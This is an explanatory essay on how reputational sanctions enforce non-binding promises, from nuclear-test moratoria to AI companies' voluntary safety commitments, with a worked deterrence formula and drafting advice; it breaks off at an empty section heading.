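# Reputational sanctions for breaking voluntary safety and arms-control commitments

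## What a reputational sanction is

A reputational sanction is the loss a party suffers because others learn that it broke a promise and trust its promises less. It matters most when the promise has no stronger means of enforcement. Governments have declared halts to nuclear testing, and AI companies have published safety measures they intend to take before releasing a model, usually without giving any court or regulator the power to hold them to these commitments. Most of the theory comes from international law, where scholars have long tried to explain why states keep agreements that nobody can enforce.

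Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, imagine an agreement between Russia and the United States to reduce their nuclear stockpiles, which Russia then breaks. Suppose that the agreement was only a joint public statement, which both governments had called non-binding, and that satellite photographs later show missiles in silos that should have been empty. The United States has no court to go to. But a third government, which is negotiating its own arms limits with Russia, has also seen the photographs. Because Russia broke its promise, that government now insists on inspections that it would otherwise have waived.

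The joint statement is a *voluntary commitment*, meaning a public promise of restraint or conduct that no court or treaty body can enforce as such. A real example came from SALT II, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty. President Carter signed it in 1979 but stopped seeking ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration denied any legal obligation under it. Reagan nevertheless announced that the United States would observe the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and for several years both sides did so. States often make non-binding promises to each other. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) drew on two databases that together hold more than 3,000 such agreements for the United States alone.

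A *breach* is conduct that the commitment, as worded at the time, ruled out. A government makes a *withdrawal* when it announces that it will stop observing its promise, and a *revision* when it announces new wording. Either may reduce trust somewhat, but neither is a breach. In practice, a revision can be hard to tell from a breach. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that export nuclear materials, keeps non-binding export guidelines, which long prevented civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States, a member, negotiated a deal with India to open that trade without going to the group first. Other members criticised the move, but in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade. Guzman and Meyer call this a "unilateral amendment", an open departure from a rule by a state that wants the others to accept a new one. A state that cheats instead hopes that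 its partners will not notice and will go on keeping their side.

The *audience* for a breach is anyone whose changed opinion can harm the breaching party, including other governments, voters, customers, staff, investors and courts. A *partner* is a party whose continued cooperation the other values on matters beyond the commitment in question. A *rival* is a party that gains from the other's losses and has little cooperation with it that either could withdraw.

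### Reciprocity, retaliation, reputation

Andrew Guzman, a law professor at Berkeley, built the best-known account of why self-interested states keep their agreements. His *Opening Comments on How International Law Works* (2008), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, summarises it as "The Three Rs of Compliance": reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. People often confuse the three, and the Russian example helps to separate them. If Washington responds to the photographs by keeping missiles it had promised to remove, that is reciprocity, because it stops performing its half of a bargain when the other half has failed. If Washington bars Russian imports to punish Moscow, at some cost to American buyers, that is retaliation. Reputation explains why the third government insists on inspections. It has no bargain with Moscow to suspend and no wish to punish anyone, but it has changed its forecast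 of what Moscow will do.

The same act can have any of these motives, which causes much of the confusion. The United States might refuse to sign the next arms agreement to punish a country for breaking the last one, or because it doubts that the country would keep the new one. As a rough test, the refusal is based on reputation if it would still make sense to a government that bore no grudge and had lost nothing by the breach.

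The distinction matters because the three fail under different conditions. Reciprocity works well where each side wants what the other supplies. Guzman and Meyer cite the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909 between the United States and Canada, which held for a century because each government knew that if it violated the treaty, the other would too. Reciprocity does little where the threat to stop complying is not credible. No state will start abusing its own citizens because another state has abused its own, and the members of a large environmental agreement are unlikely to all resume polluting because one small member defects.

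Retaliation has a different weakness. The state that punishes bears the material losses, while everyone who relies on the rule benefits, so each injured state would rather another did it. The political scientist Alexander Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, adds that the punisher may also suffer politically, because other governments may mistake the punishment for selfish bullying and penalize the state that imposed it. He still thinks Guzman underrates retaliation, because a powerful state with enough at stake will sometimes accept both kinds of loss alone.

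A government gives up nothing by lowering its expectations of a state that broke a commitment, and a hundred governments can do so without consulting each other. Guzman therefore gives reputation the main role where many states are involved. But Russia's loss in its other negotiations does not compensate the United States, so the sanction is a net loss for the two countries combined unless the prospect of it prevents the breach.

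### The chain from breach to loss

Before a broken promise costs its author anything in this way, five things have to happen:

1. The promise is clear enough for others to tell keeping it from breaking it.
2. Someone detects the breach.
3. An audience believes the evidence.
4. That audience lowers its expectations of the party's future conduct.
5. The lowered expectations cost the party something that it cares about.

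The links stand in series, so strength in four of them does not make up for a break in the fifth.

If the joint statement had promised only "substantial reductions", Moscow could have called whatever it had done substantial, and the photographs could not have proved a breach. According to Thompson, Guzman concedes that observers can infer less from a state's conduct when they are unsure what a rule means or what the state has done, and that some states that would otherwise have complied will then breach. Secrecy prevents observers from learning what a state has done, so they cannot judge whether it kept its commitment.

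The third link is easier to overlook. Guzman and Meyer argue that reputational sanctions deter too little partly because outsiders often cannot observe what the parties did. The injured party can accuse the other side, but without a disinterested adjudicator it cannot credibly show fault, and third states know that it may have its own reasons for accusing. The accusation that China broke the nuclear-test moratorium has this problem. A court or tribunal helps even when it cannot compel anyone. Abbott and Snidal, quoted in Brewster (2013), argue that legal review makes a violation more damaging to the violator's reputation because it tests allegations and defences "under accepted standards and procedures".

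Whether a proven breach changes observers' expectations of a state depends on what they expected before. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) models this by assuming that observers estimate how much a state will sacrifice to keep its word. They expect a state with a good reputation to comply if the sacrifice is no more than some amount X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount Y. Suppose X is 10 and Y is 4. If a state with a good reputation breaks a promise that required a sacrifice of 7, observers are surprised and lower their estimate. If the promise required a sacrifice of 12, they expected any state to break it and learn nothing from the breach. Guzman's example is a government in a civil war that neglects an environmental treaty because its officials cannot safely reach parts of the country. For the same reason, a state earns no trust by keeping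 an easy promise, such as a pact by Iceland not to invade Lesotho.

The model treats the state as a single long-lived person. Rachel Brewster disputes this in *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), because audiences can see when elections change a government. She takes the charge that the Bush administration violated the Geneva Conventions at Guantanamo Bay and asks what foreign governments would conclude from it. If they blame that administration's policies, the next president can repair the damage fairly easily. If they blame the American electorate, repair takes longer. If they blame the powers that the constitution gives any president in wartime, no single government can do much about it in the short term, so none has much reason to try. A breach on one subject also need not lower trust on another. Brewster imagines a Green party coming to power, which might break a trade agreement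 that limits environmental regulation but be a more reliable partner than its predecessor in environmental treaties.

The last link breaks when the party that suffers the loss does not mind it. A pariah state has little trust left to lose. Brewster points out that a government with two years left in office weighs only the damage it will suffer in those two years and leaves the rest to its successors. The link also breaks when the audience thinks worse of the party but acting on that opinion would do too much harm. If members of a climate agreement shut out a state for missing its targets, they would harm the climate further, so they may do better to offer it aid or easier terms. Brewster also notes that governments with the worst human rights records still regularly receive invitations to join new human rights treaties, which suggests that bad conduct does not automatically lead to exclusion.

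The American deal with India can be analysed in the same steps. The guidelines were clear and the United States acted openly, so nobody had to detect or prove a violation. The sanction then depended on whether the other suppliers would trust the United States less afterwards, and whether that would matter to it. In Guzman and Meyer's theory, a state that amends a rule by breaking it does damage its reputation. They don't estimate the damage in this case, but the group gave way, which suggests that the United States could bear it.

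### Binding and voluntary promises

A state that breaks a treaty may face an international tribunal or, in the World Trade Organization, an authorised suspension of trade concessions by the injured party. A party that breaks a voluntary commitment faces neither. Reciprocity still protects a joint pledge, as it did with the SALT II limits, because each side can stop complying if the other does, but a one-sided pledge lacks this protection. Other retaliation is possible but probably harder to justify. In Thompson's model, a government that backs a punishment runs a greater political risk when the legal rules are unclear, and a voluntary pledge has no legal rule for the punisher to cite. Enforcement therefore depends more on reputation.

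Unfortunately, the features of voluntary commitments that leave enforcement to reputation also weaken the reputational sanction. Guzman and Meyer describe a treaty as a more serious pledge of "reputational collateral" than a non-binding agreement, so a state that breaks a treaty loses more. They also explain why states may choose to pledge less. When two governments choose the form of their agreement, they consider three kinds of situation. In the first, both would comply with either form, so the choice makes no difference. In the second, they would comply only because breaking a treaty would damage their reputations more, so a treaty is the better choice. In the third, one of them would break even a treaty, and the greater reputational loss would achieve nothing. Governments that worry mainly about the third situation will prefer a non-binding agreement. So will those that doubt whether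 today's rule will still suit them in ten years and want an easy way to change it.

If a party chose to make its pledge in a form it could revoke at will, observers had reason to discount the pledge from the start, and a later breach partly confirms their doubts. In Guzman's model, they expected the party to keep the pledge only if doing so required little sacrifice, so a breach when it required more does not surprise them.

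The strength of this objection depends on the promise. Guzman himself, writing on Opinio Juris, places treaties and softer agreements on one spectrum of commitment, where violating some treaties has minor consequences and violating some non-binding agreements has serious ones. Guzman (2003) lists treaty form, dispute resolution and monitoring as ways to raise the stakes. A pledge that sets a number and a date and lets an outsider check compliance may well put more at risk than a vague treaty article that nobody monitors.

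*Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court*, a post on the same blog, Opinio Juris, goes further. Guzman had argued that landlocked Bolivia cannot improve its reputation by promising to keep its ports open. The post replies that most members of the court are in Bolivia's position, since they send no troops abroad and membership demands almost nothing of them. Yet it argues that they gain standing by joining, while the United States loses standing by staying out. Brewster's distinction between a reputation for keeping one's word and a reputation as a good global citizen partly weakens this argument, since the praise for joining is of the second kind. The argument is still relevant to voluntary pledges, because a party that the public has praised for an easy promise has gained standing that it could lose if exposed for breaking it, even if nobody had relied on the promise.

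### What evidence from treaties can support

Most of the research concerns treaties, so any account of voluntary commitments has to draw on it. This is defensible when explaining why states comply. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who doubt that international law achieves much, wrote that states refrain from violating treaties "for the same basic reason they refrain from violating nonlegal agreements", meaning fear of retaliation or of some loss of reputation. Guzman, who wrote his essay against them, agrees on this point and thinks an almost identical argument covers agreements that are not treaties. However, Guzman and Meyer accept the consensus view that, other things being equal, non-binding agreements influence behaviour less.

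A treaty may also come with an agreed text, a monitoring body and a forum for disputes, which put the first three links of the chain partly in place before anyone cheats. But many treaties have none of these. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, observes that some agreements create no review structure and that some demand little beyond what states already do. A treaty without inspectors is therefore a better guide to an unmonitored pledge than a treaty with them. Applying what is known about treaties to companies is a bigger step, because a theory of governments bargaining with governments explains little about customers, staff and investors, who largely make up a company's audience.

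The treaty research also lacks a good way to measure reputational costs. Brewster complains that Guzman provides no real means of assessing them, which makes reputation an "error term" that a theorist can adjust to fit whatever states do. Guzman himself had called the understanding of reputation "primitive" in 2006 and asked for quantitative work. Evidence from treaties is therefore a fair guide to where the chain tends to break, but a much poorer guide to how much a given government or company would lose by breaking a voluntary promise.

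## Working out whether lost reputation outweighs the gain from cheating

One can calculate how large a reputational loss would have to be to stop a given breach, even though nobody can measure the actual loss precisely. The method comes from the theory of repeated games, which studies parties that deal with each other repeatedly, so that how one behaves today affects how the others treat it later. A party that cheats gains once. If the others find out, it loses some of their cooperation year after year, and cheating is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds that loss.

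### The condition, step by step

Suppose the government that promised in a joint statement to empty some of its missile silos is considering secretly keeping the missiles. Let G be what it would gain by keeping them, minus any losses it expects from reciprocity or retaliation.

A government considering cheating gets cooperation worth V a year from other governments on other matters. If they learn of the breach, they withdraw a share s of that cooperation, and the government loses s × V every year from next year on.

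Later losses count for less than immediate ones. Suppose a loss of 1 next year matters as much to the government as a loss of d today. A loss of 1 two years from now then matters as much as a loss of d² today, and so on. A loss of 1 in every future year therefore matters as much as a loss of d + d² + d³ + … = d/(1−d) today. If d is 0.9, this equals 9.

The others react only if they detect the breach and believe the evidence. If p is the chance that they do, the expected loss is p × s × V × d/(1−d), and the government keeps its promise if

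G ≤ p × s × V × d/(1−d)

Suppose that keeping the missiles is worth 100, cooperation is worth 20 a year, d is 0.9 and p is 0.8. All future cooperation is then worth 20 × 9 = 180. If the others would withdraw 90% of it, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.9 × 180, or about 130, and the government does better to give up the missiles. If they would withdraw only 30%, the expected loss is about 43 and the government keeps the missiles. Better satellites would not change its decision in the second case, because the loss would be only 54 even if exposure were certain.

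A loss of 43 still deters any breach worth less than 43. This is what Guzman means when he writes that reputation "acts at the margin". It tips decisions in which the other considerations nearly balance. The inputs are also the government's own estimates when it decides, so if it wrongly believes that nobody can see into its silos, the true value of p does not deter it.

The calculation assumes that the others never resume cooperation, which is probably too severe. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, explain why permanent punishments lack credibility. They imagine oil producers who agree to abandon their production limits forever if one of them overproduces. One country does so. After some years of unrestricted competition, its president points out that her country has already lost more than it gained, and that everyone would benefit from restoring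 the limits. The others have good reason to accept, and a country considering cheating can foresee that they will. Partners who actually expect another breach are harder to win back than partners who are only punishing, but a few years of good conduct may persuade them too. If cooperation resumed after three years, the expected loss would fall from 130 to about 35.

### Which input matters most, and how to estimate each

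We can compare the inputs by how far each could fall, with the others unchanged, before the threat stopped deterring a breach worth 100.

| Input | Value in the example | Value at which deterrence fails | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of detection and belief | 0.8 | about 0.62 | 23% |
| s, share of cooperation withdrawn | 0.9 | about 0.69 | 23% |
| V, yearly value of cooperation | 20 | about 15.4 | 23% |
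| d, weight given to next year | 0.9 | about 0.87 | 3% |

The expected loss is most sensitive to d, because d affects every later year. The loss is about 274 when d is 0.95 and about 58 when d is 0.8. But s usually deserves more attention, because an analyst may have no good reason to set s at 0.9 rather than 0.3, and that choice changes the loss threefold.

G can be estimated from what the party gives up by complying. For the government this is the military advantage of the missiles, and for a company it might be the revenue from releasing a product some months earlier. G changes over time. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player behaves reliably while it would gain little by cheating, then exploits the resulting trust once it would gain a lot. Ten years of compliance when a breach was worth 20 is therefore weak evidence of what the party will do when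 a breach is worth 150.

The chance p depends on both detection and belief, so if each has a 90 percent chance, p is about 0.8. Past cases are a biased guide because the record contains only breaches that came to light. Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that governments contest accusations of non-compliance to limit the damage to their reputations, and note that nearly all of them offer some justification. A good justification can lower p if others come to doubt that a breach took place, or s if they accept that it did but excuse it.

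V should include only cooperation that others could withhold, such as agreements under negotiation or, for a company, contracts that customers could take elsewhere. A weight of d = 0.9 corresponds to a discount rate of about 11 percent a year, which might suit a long-lived institution but not necessarily the person who runs it.

There is little direct evidence on s. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, finds growing agreement that reputation matters in world politics. It also criticizes researchers for concentrating on reputation for resolve, meaning a willingness to stand firm or fight, and neglecting other types. The lack of evidence tempts analysts to choose s after the event, which is how reputation becomes Brewster's "error term". Her example is the American steel tariffs of 2002, which violated World Trade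 Organization rules. An analyst could say that the tariffs damaged American credibility in every field, or only in politically sensitive industries such as steel and textiles. The only way to avoid this problem is to commit to an estimate of s before the party acts.

### Why a breach may cost little elsewhere

Spillover is the extent to which a breach on one subject lowers trust on another. It has a large effect on s because most of what a party gains from cooperation is usually unrelated to the promise it might break. Suppose that arms agreements account for 6 of the government's 20 units a year and trade for the other 14. If its arms-control partners would withdraw nine tenths of their cooperation and its trading partners one twentieth, it would lose 5.4 + 0.7, or about 6 units a year. That makes s about 0.3, which is too low to deter the breach even though the arms-control partners would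 withdraw almost all their cooperation.

Downs, a political scientist, and Jones, a mathematician, argue that this is normal. Most earlier writers had assumed that a state has a single reputation, so breaking one agreement makes it less trusted in all others. Downs and Jones point out that a state often keeps some kinds of agreement much more reliably than others, and that its partners would be irrational to ignore this. When they wrote, the United States was paying its bills to NATO but was behind on its dues to the United Nations. Officials in each organisation knew about both records but planned according to the US record with their own organisation.

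Their everyday example is a teenager hired to build a website who turns out not to know how. A neighbour who has just met him might conclude that he is unreliable and decide not to let him look after the house. A neighbour who has employed him for years will conclude only that he is bad at programming.

Downs and Jones argue that when a state breaks an agreement, other states have reason to lower their trust only in those of its agreements that meet two conditions. The agreement must depend on the same changing costs as the broken one, and the state must value it no more than the one it broke. A recession might tempt a government to raise tariffs without affecting its ability to keep a pesticide agreement, so breaking the trade agreement gives others no reason to doubt the pesticide one. The second condition matters because a government will abandon an agreement that brings it little as soon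 as the costs of compliance rise slightly, while a valuable agreement can survive a much larger rise. When a small Haitian force turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, an American official lamented the blow to his country's credibility. Downs and Jones reply that Germany needed no reassurance, because the Germans had never imagined that Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally.

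Reputation deters a state from cheating less effectively if the only partners with reason to withdraw are those it values no more than it values the injured party, because it then loses the cooperation it can most easily do without. Downs and Jones find it disconcerting that reputation protects powerful states best, because their partners value them most.

The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record. Downs and Jones regard such threats as coercion, not as evidence that lost trust spills over into unrelated subjects. They distinguish coercion from lost trust by where a government reduces cooperation. A government that no longer trusts the other side does so where another breach would hurt it most, whereas one that wants to coerce does so where the other side will suffer most. An analyst who counts coercive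 threats as evidence of spillover will therefore set s too high.

Guzman accepts that a state may have several reputations but denies that this makes reputation unimportant. If the American reputation on trade depends only on American conduct on trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more than it would if decisions on other subjects also counted. The United States then has a stronger reason to keep its existing trade agreements if it hopes to make more. This argument works where a party wants more agreements on the same subject, but not for an arms pledge by a government that expects to make no others. That government has almost nothing to lose on arms control and, if its reputation there doesn't affect its reputation elsewhere, nothing to lose on other subjects.

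In his later book, Guzman also defends some spillover. Brewster reports that he compares it to ripples on a lake, which are strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out. He argues that a breach suggests the state gives little weight to the future, which makes it less likely to keep any promise. In the formula, observers would infer a low d, which affects the state's decisions on every subject. Brewster answers that a breach may instead reflect new policy goals, as in her example of the Green party.

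Downs and Jones themselves allow for more spillover in two situations. New states and new regimes have no separate records yet, so others must judge them on whatever they have done. Partners may also know too little to draw the fine distinctions the theory requires, since they would have to track how reliably a state keeps many different agreements and how much it values each. Parties can also create spillover deliberately by linking several commitments.

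### A survey test of spillover

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports paired survey experiments from the United States and South Korea. In October 2016, 1,098 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read that their ally South Korea had promised in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. They also read that an independent organisation had since reported on its treatment of captured North Korean special forces. Some respondents were told that South Korea had kept the treaty, and others that it had violated it. All then read about a proposed new agreement to protect historical artefacts in wartime and rated how likely South Korea was to honour it.

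In November 2016, a polling firm gave 1,000 South Koreans the same story but asked instead how likely Americans would be to believe that South Korea would keep the new agreement. The American answers measure the loss of trust, while the South Korean answers measure how much loss the violating state's public expects.

The violation lowered the Americans' expectation of compliance by 23.3 percentage points and the South Koreans' estimate of American trust by 12.6 points. The author warns against comparing the two figures, because translation and other differences between the countries may account for the gap.

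To test spillover, the author told more groups about the violation and varied whether the new agreement concerned prisoners again, artefacts or trade tariffs. Americans expected better compliance the further the subject was from the original breach, rating it 4.7 points higher for artefacts than for prisoners and another 10.0 points higher for tariffs. South Koreans also thought that Americans would trust them more on artefacts than on prisoners, by 5.9 points. But they expected no further recovery on tariffs, where the difference of 1.7 points was not statistically significant, and one wrote that they had already lost the Americans' trust.

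The American results partly support Downs and Jones. Trust was higher on subjects less related to the violation, but some damage probably remained even there. If Americans would have trusted a compliant South Korea equally on all three subjects, the violation reduced trust by about 28 points on prisoners, 23 on artefacts and 13 on tariffs, so the damage on tariffs was nearly half that on prisoners. The experiment included a compliant South Korea only for artefacts, so the other two figures depend on that assumption. If Americans would trust a compliant South Korea's promises on tariffs more than its promises about war, the damage on tariffs was larger. The author tried to address this problem by asking respondents for their reasons, and found that Americans who remained optimistic tended to say the subjects were unrelated.

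None of these numbers can be used directly as s. A 13-point fall in expected compliance does not mean that partners withdraw 13 percent of their cooperation, since they may still sign a very valuable agreement but drop a marginal one. The respondents were also members of the public judging an ally in a hypothetical case, and officials judging a rival may react differently.

For deterrence, the South Korean answers may matter more than the American ones, because a party decides according to the loss it expects. The author connects them with what the political scientist Shiping Tang calls the "cult of reputation", in which leaders worry constantly about their own state's reputation but conclude little from how others have behaved. In 2002, when George W. Bush withdrew the American signature from the treaty founding the International Criminal Court, the lawyer David Scheffer warned that other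 governments might abandon treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the author, no significant legal repercussions followed in other fields. Bush withdrew from a treaty rather than breaching one, but the case illustrates how people can fear more spillover than occurs. A party with such fears may keep a promise that it could have broken with little loss.

### Leaders who leave before the loss arrives

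The formula adds up losses over an unlimited future. Brewster points out that governments leave later losses to their successors, an argument she takes further in *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009). One can allow for this by counting only the years that a leader expects to remain in office. With s at 0.9, the expected loss falls from 130 to about 25 for a leader with two years left, about 45 with four years and about 74 with eight. A leader who cared only about losses during their own tenure would need to expect about fifteen years in office before the expected loss exceeded a gain of 100.

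Most leaders don't know how long they will stay in office. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, but Brewster notes that most commentators expected him to lose the 2002 election, so he can hardly have planned on seven years. Suppose a leader values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's but has a one-in-five chance each year of losing office. The effective weight is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, and the expected loss falls to about 37. Dictators have the same problem when they face a serious challenge at home. Leaders who care about their party's future may look further ahead, but parties also have to win elections.

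Armies are an extreme case. *War Is Governance*, an article on the laws of war, observes that near the end of a war the losing side will not obey rules that guarantee its defeat, and the winning side has little reason to fear reprisals. This argument is about reciprocity, but a short future weakens reputation in the same way.

The South Korean survey suggests that leaders may bear part of the cost before the next election. Voters who believe that a breach will damage their country's standing on many subjects may demand compliance from the current leader. However, the survey did not measure whether anyone would change their vote, and its respondents had just read about the breach in detail, whereas most voters will never hear of most breaches. The prospect of losing a large agreement that is close to being signed might be a more dependable deterrent, since the loss would fall within the leader's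 term. But if a leader counts only the next two years, the cooperation at risk would have to be worth about 81 a year to deter a breach worth 100, compared with about 15 a year with no limit on the years counted.

### Breaches that audiences approve of

An audience may also think that a party was right to break the rule. Brewster cites NATO's bombing of Serbia during the Kosovo conflict, which the United Nations Security Council had not authorised. An independent commission called it "illegal but legitimate". A government may therefore have to break a rule to be seen as a good global citizen, even though a reputation for compliance would require keeping it. Where the audience approves of the breach, s may be close to zero.

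Guzman treats the two reputations separately. Praise for stopping an atrocity is a benefit of the breach, so it belongs in G, and the state still has some reason to protect its reputation for keeping rules. This does not restore deterrence, because a larger G makes the condition harder to satisfy, just as a smaller s does. Approval is also unlikely to be universal. Partners who applaud a breach have still learned when the party will break its word, and those who could be harmed by the next breach have reason to be more careful.

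### Where the stakes are highest

Guzman concedes that other considerations outweigh the effect of international law more often in national security than in trade. In the example, a government certain to be exposed and to lose all cooperation would lose 180. If it believes that keeping the missiles is worth 500, because its survival may depend on them, no improvement in detection or publicity can make the reputational loss large enough to deter it. The expected loss also shrinks as the stakes rise, because observers who already expected the breach have no reason to withdraw cooperation.

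Downs and Jones predict almost the opposite: reputation improves compliance most in trade and security and least in human rights and the environment. They reason that states value their main security agreements highly, and that a major security shock also affects their trade and human rights agreements, so observers learn more from a breach. The two views are compatible because Downs and Jones describe the loss of reputation, while Guzman describes the gain which that loss has to outweigh. A state may lose more trust by breaking a security agreement than by any other breach and still gain more than it loses.

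*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, challenges the pessimism about security on different grounds. It argues that rationalist scholars count only the loss from being excluded from future treaties, when a violation can also mark the violator as a security threat. In the formula, this would be an additional loss alongside s × V. It could be large, since neighbours that consider a state dangerous may rearm or form an alliance against it, even if they had no cooperation with it to withdraw. But this depends on the neighbours seeing the breach as a sign of hostile intent, which is more likely with hidden missiles than with a late report to an inspection body.

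## Writing a commitment whose breach can be recognised

Whoever drafts a promise has little influence over how much cooperation others would withdraw after a breach, but can do a lot to make a breach easy to recognise. In the formula, clear wording raises p, the chance of detection and belief. Precision has a price, though. It gives potential signatories something definite to refuse, and it ties those who do sign to a view of the problem that may be out of date within a few years. The drafter has seven choices to make:

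1. **Act:** what does the party promise to do, or not to do?
2. **Threshold:** how much of the act counts, or what event triggers the duty?
3. **Date:** when does the promise start, when must the party have carried it out, and when does it lapse?
4. **Evidence:** what will the party publish?
5. **Judge:** who decides whether the party has kept its word?
6. **Exceptions:** when may the party depart from the promise, and whom must it tell?
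7. **Changes:** how may the party revise or withdraw the promise, and with how much notice?

### The act

A promise is easiest to check when outsiders can observe the act it covers without help from whoever made it. In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise "not to conduct destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing". A direct-ascent weapon is a missile launched from the Earth's surface to hit a satellite. Five months earlier, Russia had used one to destroy one of its own old satellites. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, that test left more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track, and over 2,500 pieces from a Chinese test in 2007 were still in orbit 18 years later. A state cannot hide that much debris or easily blame it on another state. The State Department official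 Eric Desautels argued that even a non-binding pledge would allow others to observe and attribute future tests, and that a treaty would take much longer (C4ISRNET, *US to encourage other nations to join ban on anti-satellite weapons testing*, 2022).

This choice of act also avoided an old dispute over definitions. Russia and China had promoted a draft treaty against weapons in space for decades, and the United States had objected to its definitions, scope and verification. A satellite that can grab another one to repair it can also grab one to disable it, so governments can keep arguing about whether it is a weapon. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies stopped trying to classify objects and began to identify irresponsible behaviour. It is much easier to establish that a missile has blown up a satellite than to agree on whether a satellite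 is a weapon.

By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution backing it, with 9 against and 9 abstentions, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. But only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite in this way, and the three that the pledge would have constrained most (Russia, China and India) stayed out. Most of the signatories gave up something they could not do anyway, so they earn little trust by complying. Even for the United States, the pledge mostly confirmed its practice since 2008, as Panda and Silverstein (2022) point out in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*. The narrow, precise promise attracted many signatories because it required little of them.

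The pledge also leaves a lot out. Panda and Silverstein note that a state may still fire the same missile at an imaginary target in orbit, which develops the weapon without making debris. The pledge doesn't cover developing such missiles, using them in a war, jamming, lasers or weapons based in orbit. In September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary confirmed that the United States had put weapons in orbit, as reported in The Korea Times' *US acknowledges for first time that it has deployed weapons in space* (2026). That December the Pentagon confirmed a Chinese test of a space-based weapon, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon says China recently tested a space weapon* (2026). Neither was a breach, because putting a weapon in orbit is not a direct-ascent test and China had never made the pledge. Precise wording therefore protects a party from false accusations and exposes it to true ones, but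 it also lets a party do much of what worries its partners without breaking its word.

### The threshold, and if-then commitments

The word "destructive" gives the anti-satellite pledge a simple threshold, since a missile either breaks up a satellite or doesn't. Other acts vary by degree. For example, governments that have halted nuclear tests still disagree about how small an explosion counts as a test.

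AI companies face a similar difficulty in deciding which models their promises cover. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, on subjects such as safety testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. Where the final text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* mentions particular models, it applies only to those "overall more powerful" than the company's current most advanced model, a phrase it does not define. The threshold also rises every time a company improves its best model, so two companies could release equally capable models and the commitments would cover only one of them. A smaller model that was unusually good at chemistry might not be covered.

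An *if-then commitment* uses a model's capabilities as its threshold. The party promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability, and to delay development or release if the safeguards are not ready. In the main example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), the capability, or "tripwire", is being able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model has this capability may release the model only in ways that prevent a determined user from obtaining such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't do both may not release the model or even store it.

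Someone then has to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give novices basic equipment and compare how well they make the weapon with and without the model, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or ask the model exam questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy exam is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may only have memorised similar questions. A model can also fail because the testers prompted it badly. The Carnegie paper therefore recommends a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near. A drafter could define this earlier threshold as a score on a named test, which outsiders can check more easily than "a substantial chance". However, the company may sometimes have to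 delay a harmless model, and the test may become a poor measure once its questions leak into training data.

Signatories are easier to find for a conditional commitment. A company that expects the capability in twenty years can sign alongside one that expects it next year, because the promise requires almost nothing of the first company for now. But years of easy compliance give observers little evidence of what a company will do once a model reaches the tripwire.

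When a trigger is vague, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has been met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. The post argues that models have since met such conditions or nearly met them, so companies should pause. A company that had signed the promise could reply that "nearly" is not enough, or that the behaviour only looked deceptive, and the text would not settle the dispute. The safeguard needs to be as precise as the trigger. In 2024 Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose safeguards case by case, so outsiders who learned that a model had reached a level could not have told which safeguard was missing.

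### The date

A party accused of breaking a commitment that has no deadline can always say it is still working on it. The White House commitments set no deadlines for companies. They last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, and people could disagree about when that happens.

Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 was much clearer. He announced that it would run from 6 August to 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States also refrained from testing (Bidgood and Revill, 2026, *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*). Any Soviet test during those months would have been a breach. Afterwards he could extend the halt, as he did several times, or resume testing without breaking his word. A short fixed term is easier to accept, but partners can't plan far ahead around it.

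A condition can replace the end date if others can tell when it has been met. In 2019, after the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles until American ones appeared in "the corresponding regions". Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to the same study, writes that the United States later made temporary deployments, yet Russia kept its moratorium until August 2025. It was never clear whether a missile brought in for a short exercise would release Russia from its promise. The meaning of "deploy" mattered too. Russia fired an Oreshnik intermediate-range missile in combat in November 2024, and Stefanovich argues that this was not a deployment, which would mean that Russia could use in war a missile it had promised not to deploy.

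### The evidence

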